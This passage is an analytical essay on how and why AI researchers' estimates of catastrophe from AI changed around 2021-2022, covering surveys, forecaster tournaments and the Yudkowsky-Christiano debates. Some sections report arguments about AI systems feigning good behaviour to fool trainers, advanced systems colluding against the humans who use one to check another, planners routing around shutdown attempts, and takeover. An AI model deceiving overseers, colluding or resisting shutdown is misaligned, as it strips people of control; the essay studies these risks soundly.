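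The two pieces of evidence are also easier to reconcile than the argument suggested. Eleven percent of 117 people is about 13, roughly the number at the lunch. Some of the guests came from outside MIRI, though, which is harder to explain because the recount found almost nobody outside MIRI above 80%. Perhaps several guests had estimates between 75% and 80%, had not answered the survey, or had become more worried since.

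### How the count depends on the threshold

Depending on what counts as high, someone could correctly say of Bensinger's survey either that most researchers thought the risk was high or that hardly anyone did. At least 13 of the 44 respondents gave 50% or more on the misalignment question, and four of those gave exactly 50%. Most of the technical researchers at the organisations in Bensinger's old forecast gave more than 10%, even on the research question.

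Whether a person counts as holding a high estimate can also depend on the question. One respondent gave 90% for misalignment but only 20% for harm from too little technical safety research, explaining that such research was necessary but not sufficient. Another gave 96% for misalignment, but said the answer might be more like 85% if the question excluded disasters caused by developers who did not care what their systems did.

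The result also depends on who counts as a researcher. Five respondents gave 10%, or very close to it, on both questions. Four of them were strategy researchers or general staff, so counting only technical researchers leaves one of these low answers. A wider definition could move the result either way, because Bensinger had not approached most independent researchers and students, and nobody had counted how many of them were pessimists.

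### Garfinkel's case against extra deference

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He wrote most of it after the essay on dying with dignity, because he thought a fair number of people had become more frightened than they needed to be. He was especially concerned about newcomers, who might not know how varied opinion was, and about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring.

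His evidence was a list of predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would exceed human ability, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with a modest amount of computing power to find some key insights and build a system that would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.
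- He treated the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive by the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thought they still had large gaps.

The last of these bears on when Yudkowsky changed his mind. Garfinkel dates Yudkowsky's remembered estimate of a roughly 50% chance of doom to the early 2010s, though Yudkowsky gave no date when he mentioned it in the April essay. If Garfinkel is right, the rise from even odds to near certainty could have taken most of a decade. But he may have been relying only on Yudkowsky's remark, so his date is weak evidence.

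Garfinkel said that he had picked the examples to show a particular bias, and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in the post. This is a strange way to assess a forecaster, since anyone who makes enough bold predictions will make some bad ones, and a list of only those can't show how often they occur. Garfinkel defended his selection by saying that Yudkowsky's admirers already knew about the successes.

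He also gave his own estimate, a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for existential risk from misaligned AI this century. These figures don't show that he had raised his estimate, although his premises in the review of Carlsmith's report had multiplied to 0.4%, about a tenth as much. The review covered a narrower question with an earlier deadline, and its result had been lower than he expected.

### The replies

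Richard Ngo thought the post's central claim was far too strong. He argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" in a new field, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought he was mainly valuable for showing people which ideas to take seriously. Effective altruists had moved towards those ideas over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

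Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities. The first person to take a theory seriously is not always the best judge of whether it is true, and may have done so early because they were too confident. This seems right about the number to methodical readers and admirers alike, because originality is a reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but little reason to prefer 99% to 60%.

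Another weakness of Ngo's comparison with the wider movement is that people may have moved towards Yudkowsky partly by deferring to him, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence that he was right.

Rohin Shah and Ngo then argued about whether the exact number matters. Shah gave the example of preventing engineered pandemics. If AI is 99.99% likely to destroy humanity anyway, preventing a pandemic saves the future in only one world in 10,000. At 95% it is one in 20, and at 50% one in two. A funder who adopts the highest figure would therefore abandon nearly everything else. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's literal numbers. He would correct for the overconfidence, work out what each coherent view recommends, and look for a compromise.

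Shah mentioned in passing that he put doom from AI below 50%. That is consistent with both his old figure of about 10% and a figure of 40%, but it rules out his having joined the pessimists by June 2022. Ngo, also in passing, first gave 10% as his probability that Yudkowsky's main claims were correct, then said on reflection that it was maybe 15% or 20%. This change doesn't show that his estimate of catastrophe rose, because he could reject Yudkowsky's picture and still expect disaster by some other route.

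Another commenter, who also thought Yudkowsky overconfident, suggested moving towards "we're probably doomed" but not towards 99%. The commenter argued that between about 2004 and 2014 there had been hardly anyone better to listen to on AI risk than Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel conceded after the discussion that he had not done enough to support his main claim. He had asserted that Yudkowsky's bad predictions at least cancelled out his experience and originality, without showing how to weigh them. He said that he should have either defended the claim or offered the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and confident predictions.

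### Deference or good arguments

Garfinkel's best evidence of deference was the reaction to Yudkowsky's April essay. The essay contained no substantial new argument, yet it alarmed a lot of people, and Garfinkel could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if somebody else had written it. One reply was that Yudkowsky had just spent months publishing hundreds of thousands of words on why alignment is hard, so readers were not reacting to his name alone. But people can follow every step of his arguments and still defer to him on how much they prove, because he sounds certain and has thought about it for longer.

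Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that the field needed people who could have produced the document themselves, rather than people who read it and nod along, so he was not asking for deference. Defenders pointed out that he becomes the bottleneck if everyone waits for his insights. But when he complained about being the only responsible adult, he seemed to critics to be telling readers that he was smarter and they should trust him. An author can cause deference without wanting it, so his intentions don't show how much people deferred to him.

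Anyone who did defer to his estimate had to guess what it was. Shah had heard 99.99% second-hand. Someone else thought that figure assumed no "miracles" and that his real estimate was around 95%. The odds at 99.99% are more than 500 times the odds at 95%. Another commenter suspected, partly from the style of a comment, that he had written one of the two most pessimistic MIRI answers in the May 2021 survey.

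It would take a lot of deference to push a moderate researcher above 80%. Imagine someone whose own reasoning gives 20%, and who takes a weighted average of that and 99% for Yudkowsky:

- With a weight of 20% on Yudkowsky, the result is 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 99% ≈ 36%.
- To reach 80%, the weight on Yudkowsky has to be about 76%.

Mild deference would therefore raise the field's average without adding many people to the count the April participants were disputing. If 35% of researchers did hold estimates above 80%, either a large group was deferring almost completely or many had found the case convincing for themselves.

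The guests at that lunch may have known Yudkowsky's friends and adopted their view, heard better arguments than other people had, or sought out that company because they were already worried. We can't tell which from their shared contacts. A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the LessWrong notice of Garfinkel's post, also suggested that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly don't bother to engage with him or the communities around him. If so, the guests would seem more unanimous than the field.

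People in close contact with Yudkowsky often still disagreed with him. Christiano had argued with him for years, and still gave a far lower estimate. Three of the five MIRI respondents in May 2021 gave between 66% and 70% rather than near 100%, though they had presumably had more exposure than almost anyone to Yudkowsky and his arguments. This counts against the idea that people around him simply copied his conclusion. It also fits poorly with the idea that his arguments compel near certainty in anyone who understands them.

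A better test would ask each researcher for two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also gives weight to other people's views. The gap between them would show the effect of deference. Ngo came close to this when he said that his two figures for Yudkowsky's view were about the same, because deferring to Yudkowsky and deferring to everyone who thinks he is totally wrong cancelled out. Bensinger's survey did not specify which kind of number to give. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky always gives the first kind while others usually give the second, so some of the gap between Yudkowsky and the rest of the field may come from different interpretations of what a stated probability means.

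## Machine-learning researchers and forecasters as a comparison

People outside the alignment community also saw language models improve a great deal between 2019 and 2022. If that progress were enough to make catastrophe look more likely, their estimates should have risen too. The typical machine-learning researcher's estimate did not rise, although the share who gave very high estimates tripled. Most professional forecasters gave low estimates.

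### Machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers almost identical questions in 2016 and again between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The second survey began just after Yudkowsky's bleakest statements and ended four months before ChatGPT's release. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the survey went to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major conferences, and that 738 (17%) replied.

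Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 50% row below comes from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

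| Measure | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% |
| Respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 50% | 3% | 9% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2061 | 2059 |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |

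Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, which suggests that AI had not progressed much faster than they expected in 2016. AI Impacts describes the forecast as about eight years shorter because the wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years are the time that passed between the two forecasts. Cotra, by contrast, brought her median date forward by about ten years between 2020 and August 2022.

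Even the two-year change may mean little, because the wording of the question made a difference of 17 years. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reports an average wait of 29 years among people asked to name a year for a given probability, and 46 years among those asked to name a probability for a given year.

### How the median stayed at 5%

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. If the median is 5% and six researchers out of a hundred raise their estimates from 10% to 70%, the median stays at 5% because all six were already above it, but the mean rises by 0.06 × 60 = 3.6 percentage points. In the real surveys, the share of respondents at 50% or above grew by six points and the mean rose by five, so a small group with much higher estimates could account for most of the increase in the mean.

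The 2022 median of 5% also depended on a small number of answers, because people tend to answer in round numbers and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If about 15 more of the 738 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%, and the survey would have looked like evidence that researchers across the field had become more worried. A quarter of respondents gave 0%.

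Answers to two questions that AI Impacts added in 2022 show the same sensitivity. The median probability was 5% that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% that people's inability to control AI would cause it, although the first event includes the second and so can't be less likely. A different group of about 150 people answered each question, and Grace pointed out that the middle of the range was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

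The increase in the share of respondents at 50% or above is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true share had still been 3%, we would expect about 22 such people among 738 respondents, and rarely more than 31. The reported 9% is about 66 people. But the two samples are six years apart, so we can't tell from them when the share grew.

Some of those 66 may have been alignment researchers, who publish at the same conferences. The participants AI Impacts thanks by name include at least one, Alexander Turner. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that such people are too few to matter. In its 2023 survey, only about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and people who had barely thought about it gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good defence of the median, but a group of up to 10% could still make up much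 of a 9% tail.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk, and that he objected to having to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. He may be right that this raises the estimates, but it matters less for the change since 2016 because the earlier respondents had to make the same assumption.

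### Forecasters who studied the arguments

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's six premises. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead. The group began in 2022, discussed their answers, and last updated them in May 2023.

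| What happens by 2070 | Superforecasters' median, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 58% | 42% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

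Their median for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of the separate medians. Their probability for the first three premises together was 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21% in 2021. Their final estimate was far below his because they expected people to prevent or contain the damage.

News about capabilities most directly affects the first premise, which the superforecasters already gave an 80% probability. If they had become certain of it and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would have risen only from 1% to 1.25%. Carlsmith wrote that their answers had moved him somewhat, but not heavily, in their direction.

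The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

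Some participants doubted that the discussion was a fair test. One said there was hardly any arguing in their subgroup. Another recalled that the debate, which covered 59 questions over nearly three months, achieved little after the first couple of weeks. The experts were also unusual in that 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller 2023 project was a better test of whether the arguments could persuade sceptics. A group of people concerned about AI risk spent eight weeks studying and debating it with eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned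 group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The two groups nearly agreed on how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet their final estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what had happened to other species when humans arrived. Part of the gap also comes from the definition of catastrophe, which covered only extinction and a near-total collapse of population or the economy. The groups were closer on a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

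Three of the six concerned participants whose estimates fell said they had become less worried because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, an advance in capabilities that had alarmed other people.

Some good forecasters gave higher figures. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Its eleven members' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave 14%, still far above the superforecasters' 1%. Samotsvety's question had a later deadline and counted any takeover, which explains some of the difference. Most of the team had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, so the two groups reached very different estimates after considering the same argument.

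None of these forecasts has a counterpart from before 2021, so they can't show whether forecasters became more worried. But they are evidence that people can follow AI closely and expect it to become very powerful without being pessimists.

### Whether outsiders were paying attention

Perhaps outsiders would have changed their estimates if they had followed the news more closely. Some evidence for this comes from the superforecasters. A tournament participant recalled that many of them suspected recent progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 probably cost about $60 million. They made their last tournament forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

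That excuse doesn't apply to machine-learning researchers, who build these systems. Their answers also show that they noticed what happened next. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* reports that their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, twelve years earlier than in the survey a year before. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, close to the 48% in 2022.

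AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so some of the twelve-year change in timelines may come from surveying different people. The respondents also expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047 but not to be able to replace people in every occupation until 2116, which is hard to make sense of. Still, timelines changed a lot while the median risk estimate stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capabilities alone drove the pessimistic turn.

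Many machine-learning researchers may not know the arguments for danger well. Field asked AI experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Experts who knew less about such concepts were more likely to think of AI as a controllable tool. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

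Unfamiliarity explains only a little of the disagreement, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

Field also had participants read one of four short texts, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project also barely changed their views after spending about 80 hours on the subject.

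### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have mostly asked about something other than the probability of catastrophe. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not the main answer. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. According to AI Impacts, the response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey.

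Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a much more pessimistic group. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But Epoch AI likens their views to those common in the AI safety community, so they are a poor sample of outsiders.

A survey result can easily be mistaken for a probability that nobody gave, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes a dispute over a 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030. Panel members had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match in 2030, and the institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out.

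In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this without having raised their estimates of catastrophe. Someone who has always put the chance of human extinction at 5% could reasonably want to slow down, and could become more insistent as the technology gets closer.

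AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. They could show whether the median or the tail has moved since 2023. In 2026 the 2023 figures were still the standard comparison. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and used the 2023 figures as the human benchmark. The models' 10% is twice the researchers' median, but the models were trained on human writing, including years of argument about p(doom), so their answers are not an independent opinion.

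## Reasons given for moving and for holding steady

Alignment researchers explained their views at length in 2021 and 2022, mostly while arguing with each other. Many of their arguments were about how dangerous AI is, and someone can believe such an argument for years without changing their estimate. A reason explains a rise in someone's estimate only if something about that reason changed for them around the time of the rise. That change should also be missing among the researchers who held steady.

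Few people have a clear enough record for that test. Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith all became more pessimistic at some point. Christiano's estimates hardly changed, Shah's show no rise after 2020, and Leike became more hopeful.

### The conversations of autumn 2021

Between early September and late November 2021, Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, Christiano, Cotra, Shah and others in online chats, which MIRI published almost unedited. He called the situation "incredibly grim" in a discussion that MIRI's index dates to early September, about two months before MIRI published it.

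On 14 September Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a "miracle" would save humanity. Yudkowsky answered that he did not find numbers helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one if he had it. Ngo asked whether the chance was more or less than 10%, and he said less. He attributed much of the low probability to how unprepared people were to use a lucky surprise, rather than to the chance of getting one. Since he thought survival required a miracle, his answer implies that he already put the chance of catastrophe above 90% more than six months before the essay on dying with dignity.

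His main argument to Ngo was that preventing everyone else from building dangerous AI would take a system that searches through possible courses of events and picks the ones that reach its goal. He thought the same ability would make the system hard to correct. Soares compared this to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, and so must refocus in fog and change direction when somebody puts up a mirror. People who try to shut the system down are like the fog, and people who try to change its plans are like the mirrors.

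Ngo agreed that a lot of this kind of planning would be dangerous, but doubted that such a tidy theory described the systems people would build first. He asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky replied that it was too simple for that, because it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect, which everybody already knew. He added that there are only two examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo saw this as a reason for caution, because people have often overrated theories that fit the data they already had.

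Ngo said at the end of the session that he hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to move once he had thought it over, but probably not most of the way.

### Takeoff speed

Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point it would double the pace of the whole field, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He argued that if a system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, another system would have been able to do it in a month years earlier.

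Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until everyone was dead. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain design but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 it has grown about 22,000-fold, although the two piles are nearly identical.

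Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful and should therefore find the profitable steps in between. Carl Shulman, formerly of MIRI, took Christiano's side in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He cited a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, but measured progress in computer hardware and software had been quite continuous.

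Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain. He told Ngo that his views didn't rule out a period in which AI boosts the economy without threatening anyone. In a note added that November, he said he would be very pleasantly surprised if it lasted five years.

Takeoff speed affects the risk because gradual progress gives people time to practise on systems that can't yet kill everyone. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter statement of the pessimistic case, begins with the claim that AI able to do science would vastly outperform people immediately or very quickly.

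Takeoff speed is a poor explanation of who raised their estimates of catastrophe. Yudkowsky already expected a sudden takeoff when he debated Hanson in 2008. Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff by the spring of 2021, but his later estimates of catastrophe stayed close to his old one. On 21 September 2021, Shah wrote in response to the conversations that one of Yudkowsky's points, about regulation keeping AI out of the economy, moved him somewhat towards a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, but he wasn't sure how much it changed his p(doom).

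For example, someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if takeoff is fast and 8% if it is slow. If they raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 15% to 25%, their overall estimate would only rise from 12.8% to 16%. Only Shah's increase in 2020, from about 5% to about 9%, clearly fits this explanation, and it came before the period in question.

### Learning by trial and error

Yudkowsky collected his reasons for despair in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He set a low bar for success: an AI that carried out some task big enough to protect the world, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argued that they had to get it right on the "first critical try", the first time they ran a system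 strong enough to kill everyone if misaligned.

He accepted that researchers can learn things from weaker systems before then, but doubted that the lessons would carry over. Some problems may appear only in very intelligent systems, such as a system deliberately looking well behaved to fool the people training it. If this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, around half of them first appear after AI has started to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict and reproduce all of them and find solutions that still worked on far more capable systems.

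How hopeless this looks depends on how independent the problems are. Suppose there are ten late problems, and researchers have a 90% chance of solving each one in advance. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they are ten versions of one problem, the chance is 90%.

Christiano agreed in his reply that people have to succeed on the first critical try. But he objected that Yudkowsky kept moving from this to the different claim that nobody can learn much about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thought researchers could learn a great deal that way, much as they do in other fields. He worried more that nothing would force a company to use what they had learned, since it could build the next system without having solved the problem. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder without adding as much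 to the scientific one.

Researchers who expected less from trial and error tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo doubted that early failures would help much, and all three gave or implied estimates above 60%. Christiano, Shah and Carlsmith expected more from early failures and gave much lower figures. Kokotajlo did not work at MIRI, so the pattern extends beyond its staff. A member of DeepMind's alignment team made the same objection as Christiano in the team's poll.

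Still, none of these people is on record as having changed their mind about trial and error in 2021 or 2022. Disagreement about it explains well why Yudkowsky's estimate was so much higher than Christiano's, but not why anyone's estimate went up. The match between people's views on trial and error and their estimates may also be partly circular, because someone who is already pessimistic for other reasons will tend to expect less from early warnings.

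### Help from AI systems

Christiano and Leike both hoped that AI would do much of the work of aligning its successors. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people could not rely on such help where it mattered most. He reasoned that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be weaker than they are in that field. A plan powerful enough to save the world would, in his view, depend on things the AI had worked out and they had not. He thought using one AI to check another would not solve this, because sufficiently advanced systems could make a deal at humanity's expense.

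Christiano replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. He also rejected the idea that one system would have to save the world with a single action. Weaker systems could help with alignment research, produce convincing evidence of danger, and make agreements between developers easier to enforce. Each would lower the risk for whoever builds the next system.

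Shulman had already defended a version of this hope in 2013, while he worked at MIRI. Leike fits the explanation best, since he relied on help from AI and became more optimistic, though the changes of mind he described were mainly about how well language models had turned out. But Yudkowsky had been sceptical of Christiano's version for years before 2021, and nobody discussed here is known to have raised an estimate because they stopped believing that AI could help.

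### Governments after Covid

Yudkowsky and Ngo drew different lessons from the pandemic. Yudkowsky pointed out that the FDA had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests while the official ones were giving bad results. He thought it more likely than not that any particular government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007.

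Ngo suggested that governments might be very willing to restrict a new technology, even at colossal expense, because of a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said that by that logic the world should have agreed on an effective ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it hadn't. But when Ngo mentioned lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected them and had thought Covid would spread through everyone.

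Christiano is the clearest example of someone who became more pessimistic because of Covid, though he never worked out by how much. One LessWrong commenter thought this change counted against his optimism, since someone confident about alignment shouldn't mispredict something so relevant. Another replied that the pandemic was evidence about whether people would adopt a solution, not whether researchers could find one.

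Covid can't account for most of Yudkowsky's pessimism. Ngo asked him to imagine that only the American and British governments could develop AGI, and then that the United States was ten years ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought people would be vastly safer in both cases but still put their chance of survival below 50%. Soares cited Covid too, but his estimate in 2022 was no higher than in 2014. Carlsmith gave a different reason for revising his estimate.

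Covid therefore remains the explanation for a small, unmeasured rise outside MIRI. It is also the only reason listed here that a leading prosaic alignment researcher gave at the time for becoming more pessimistic.

### The failure of one's own research

*AGI Ruin* also mentions that MIRI researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to bring about the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky treated this failure as evidence that the problem is hard.

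How much evidence it provides depends on how likely MIRI was to succeed in the first place. Imagine two people who both think there is a 50% chance that a usable formula exists. One of them works at MIRI and thinks the team had an 80% chance of finding it if so. The other is an outsider who would have said 30%. After the team fails, their estimates that a formula exists are:

- at MIRI: (0.50 × 0.20) ÷ (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50) ≈ 17%;
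- outside: (0.50 × 0.70) ÷ (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50) ≈ 41%.

They learn of the same failure, and only the person who had high hopes for the team loses most of their confidence.

Christiano said in April 2023 that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. He was answering a question about how much of his hope rested on what his own organization, the Alignment Research Center, might discover, and how much more pessimistic he would be if every alignment researcher left the field. He thought it was quite unclear how hard the problem was.

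Some people outside MIRI may have lost faith in an approach without saying so. One commenter speculated that this was why several safety researchers had left OpenAI. Another had heard, though not from the researchers themselves, that they simply weren't excited about the work the company wanted them to do.

On the available evidence, this explanation fits only MIRI, and it fits Yudkowsky better than Soares, who was already very pessimistic in 2014, before the failed research push began. Carlsmith's estimate rose without any comparable failure.

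### Surprise at new models

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had "shifted a lot" because of the rise of deep learning and AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go by playing against itself. He had argued against Hanson that AI would advance suddenly, and he thought events between 2015 and 2020 had gone even further in that direction than he had predicted, which he counted as his own mistake. The systems that changed his mind came before the models of 2022, and by September 2021 he had already put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%.

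People can also react very differently to the same model, as an example with Bayes' rule shows. Let F be the claim that AI will be able to take over before anyone knows how to align it. When a new model appears, a person's odds on F should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such a model if F is true ÷ chance of such a model if F is false)

Ana expects gradual progress and puts F at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Tom expects a sudden jump and puts F at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A company then releases a model far better than anything before it.

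Ana thinks leaps like this are rare unless AI is getting out of control, so she gives the model a 30% chance of appearing if F is true and 10% if F is false. Tom thinks AI progress is full of leaps whether or not it ends badly, so he gives the model a 50% chance of appearing if F is true and 40% if F is false.

- Ana's odds become 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, and her estimate rises from 20% to 43%.
- Tom's odds become 9 × 1.25 = 11.25, and his estimate rises from 90% to 92%.

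So if the new models were a break with the trend, people like Christiano should have changed their estimates the most. But Ana might decide that the model fits the trend. In that case, the model is equally likely whether or not F is true, and she stays at 20%. She might even find it reassuring, as one of the useful, harmless systems she expected to come first. If she thinks such a model is half as likely if F is true as if F is false, her odds fall to 1 to 8 and her estimate to 11%.

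Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in this way about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly and was surprisingly capable. Christiano said that such models improve continuously as companies make them larger, and that the first version was almost useless. Later in the conversations, Yudkowsky described one piece of news as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his own. Soon afterwards he suggested that EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames, might falsify Christiano's view.

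Nearly everyone in the field saw the AI models released in 2022, but few people are known to have raised their estimates of catastrophe because of them. Cotra shortened her AI timelines without giving an estimate of catastrophe, Leike became more hopeful, and the median machine-learning researcher's estimate did not change. Carlsmith raised his estimate in May 2022, when some of that year's models were already out, but did not cite them as a reason.

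### Second thoughts about an earlier number

Carlsmith said that he had been wrong. He had noticed how calm his 5% estimate assumed he would be once dangerous systems existed. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *AGI Ruin*. He describes young scientists who take on a hard problem optimistically, ignore veterans' warnings, and become cynical veterans themselves after failing. He argues that if the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody will live to become a veteran, so people who can see this coming should adopt the veteran's view immediately.

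Researchers reached very different estimates from the same principle, that people should hold today whatever view they expect to hold later. They still had to work out what that later view would be. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%, while someone who expects every future discovery to be bad news would end up nearly certain of catastrophe.

Carlsmith is the only clear case of a researcher having second thoughts about an earlier estimate. Yudkowsky had avoided writing down a number, so he had none to reconsider. Soares and Garfinkel both got lower overall probabilities from Carlsmith's premises than they would have given directly, but neither was revising an old belief. Christiano said he sometimes did the opposite and anchored on his earlier answers.

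### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano complained during the conversations that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past events without having predicted them. He pressed for bets that could be settled before any catastrophe, but the two had trouble finding any because they expected much the same things until quite late in AI development. One exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

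*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market page, quotes the forecast Christiano published in February 2022. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by the 2025 contest and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. His first estimate for gold was below 4%, but he raised it after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky gave AI a more than 16% chance of being capable of gold by the end of 2025.

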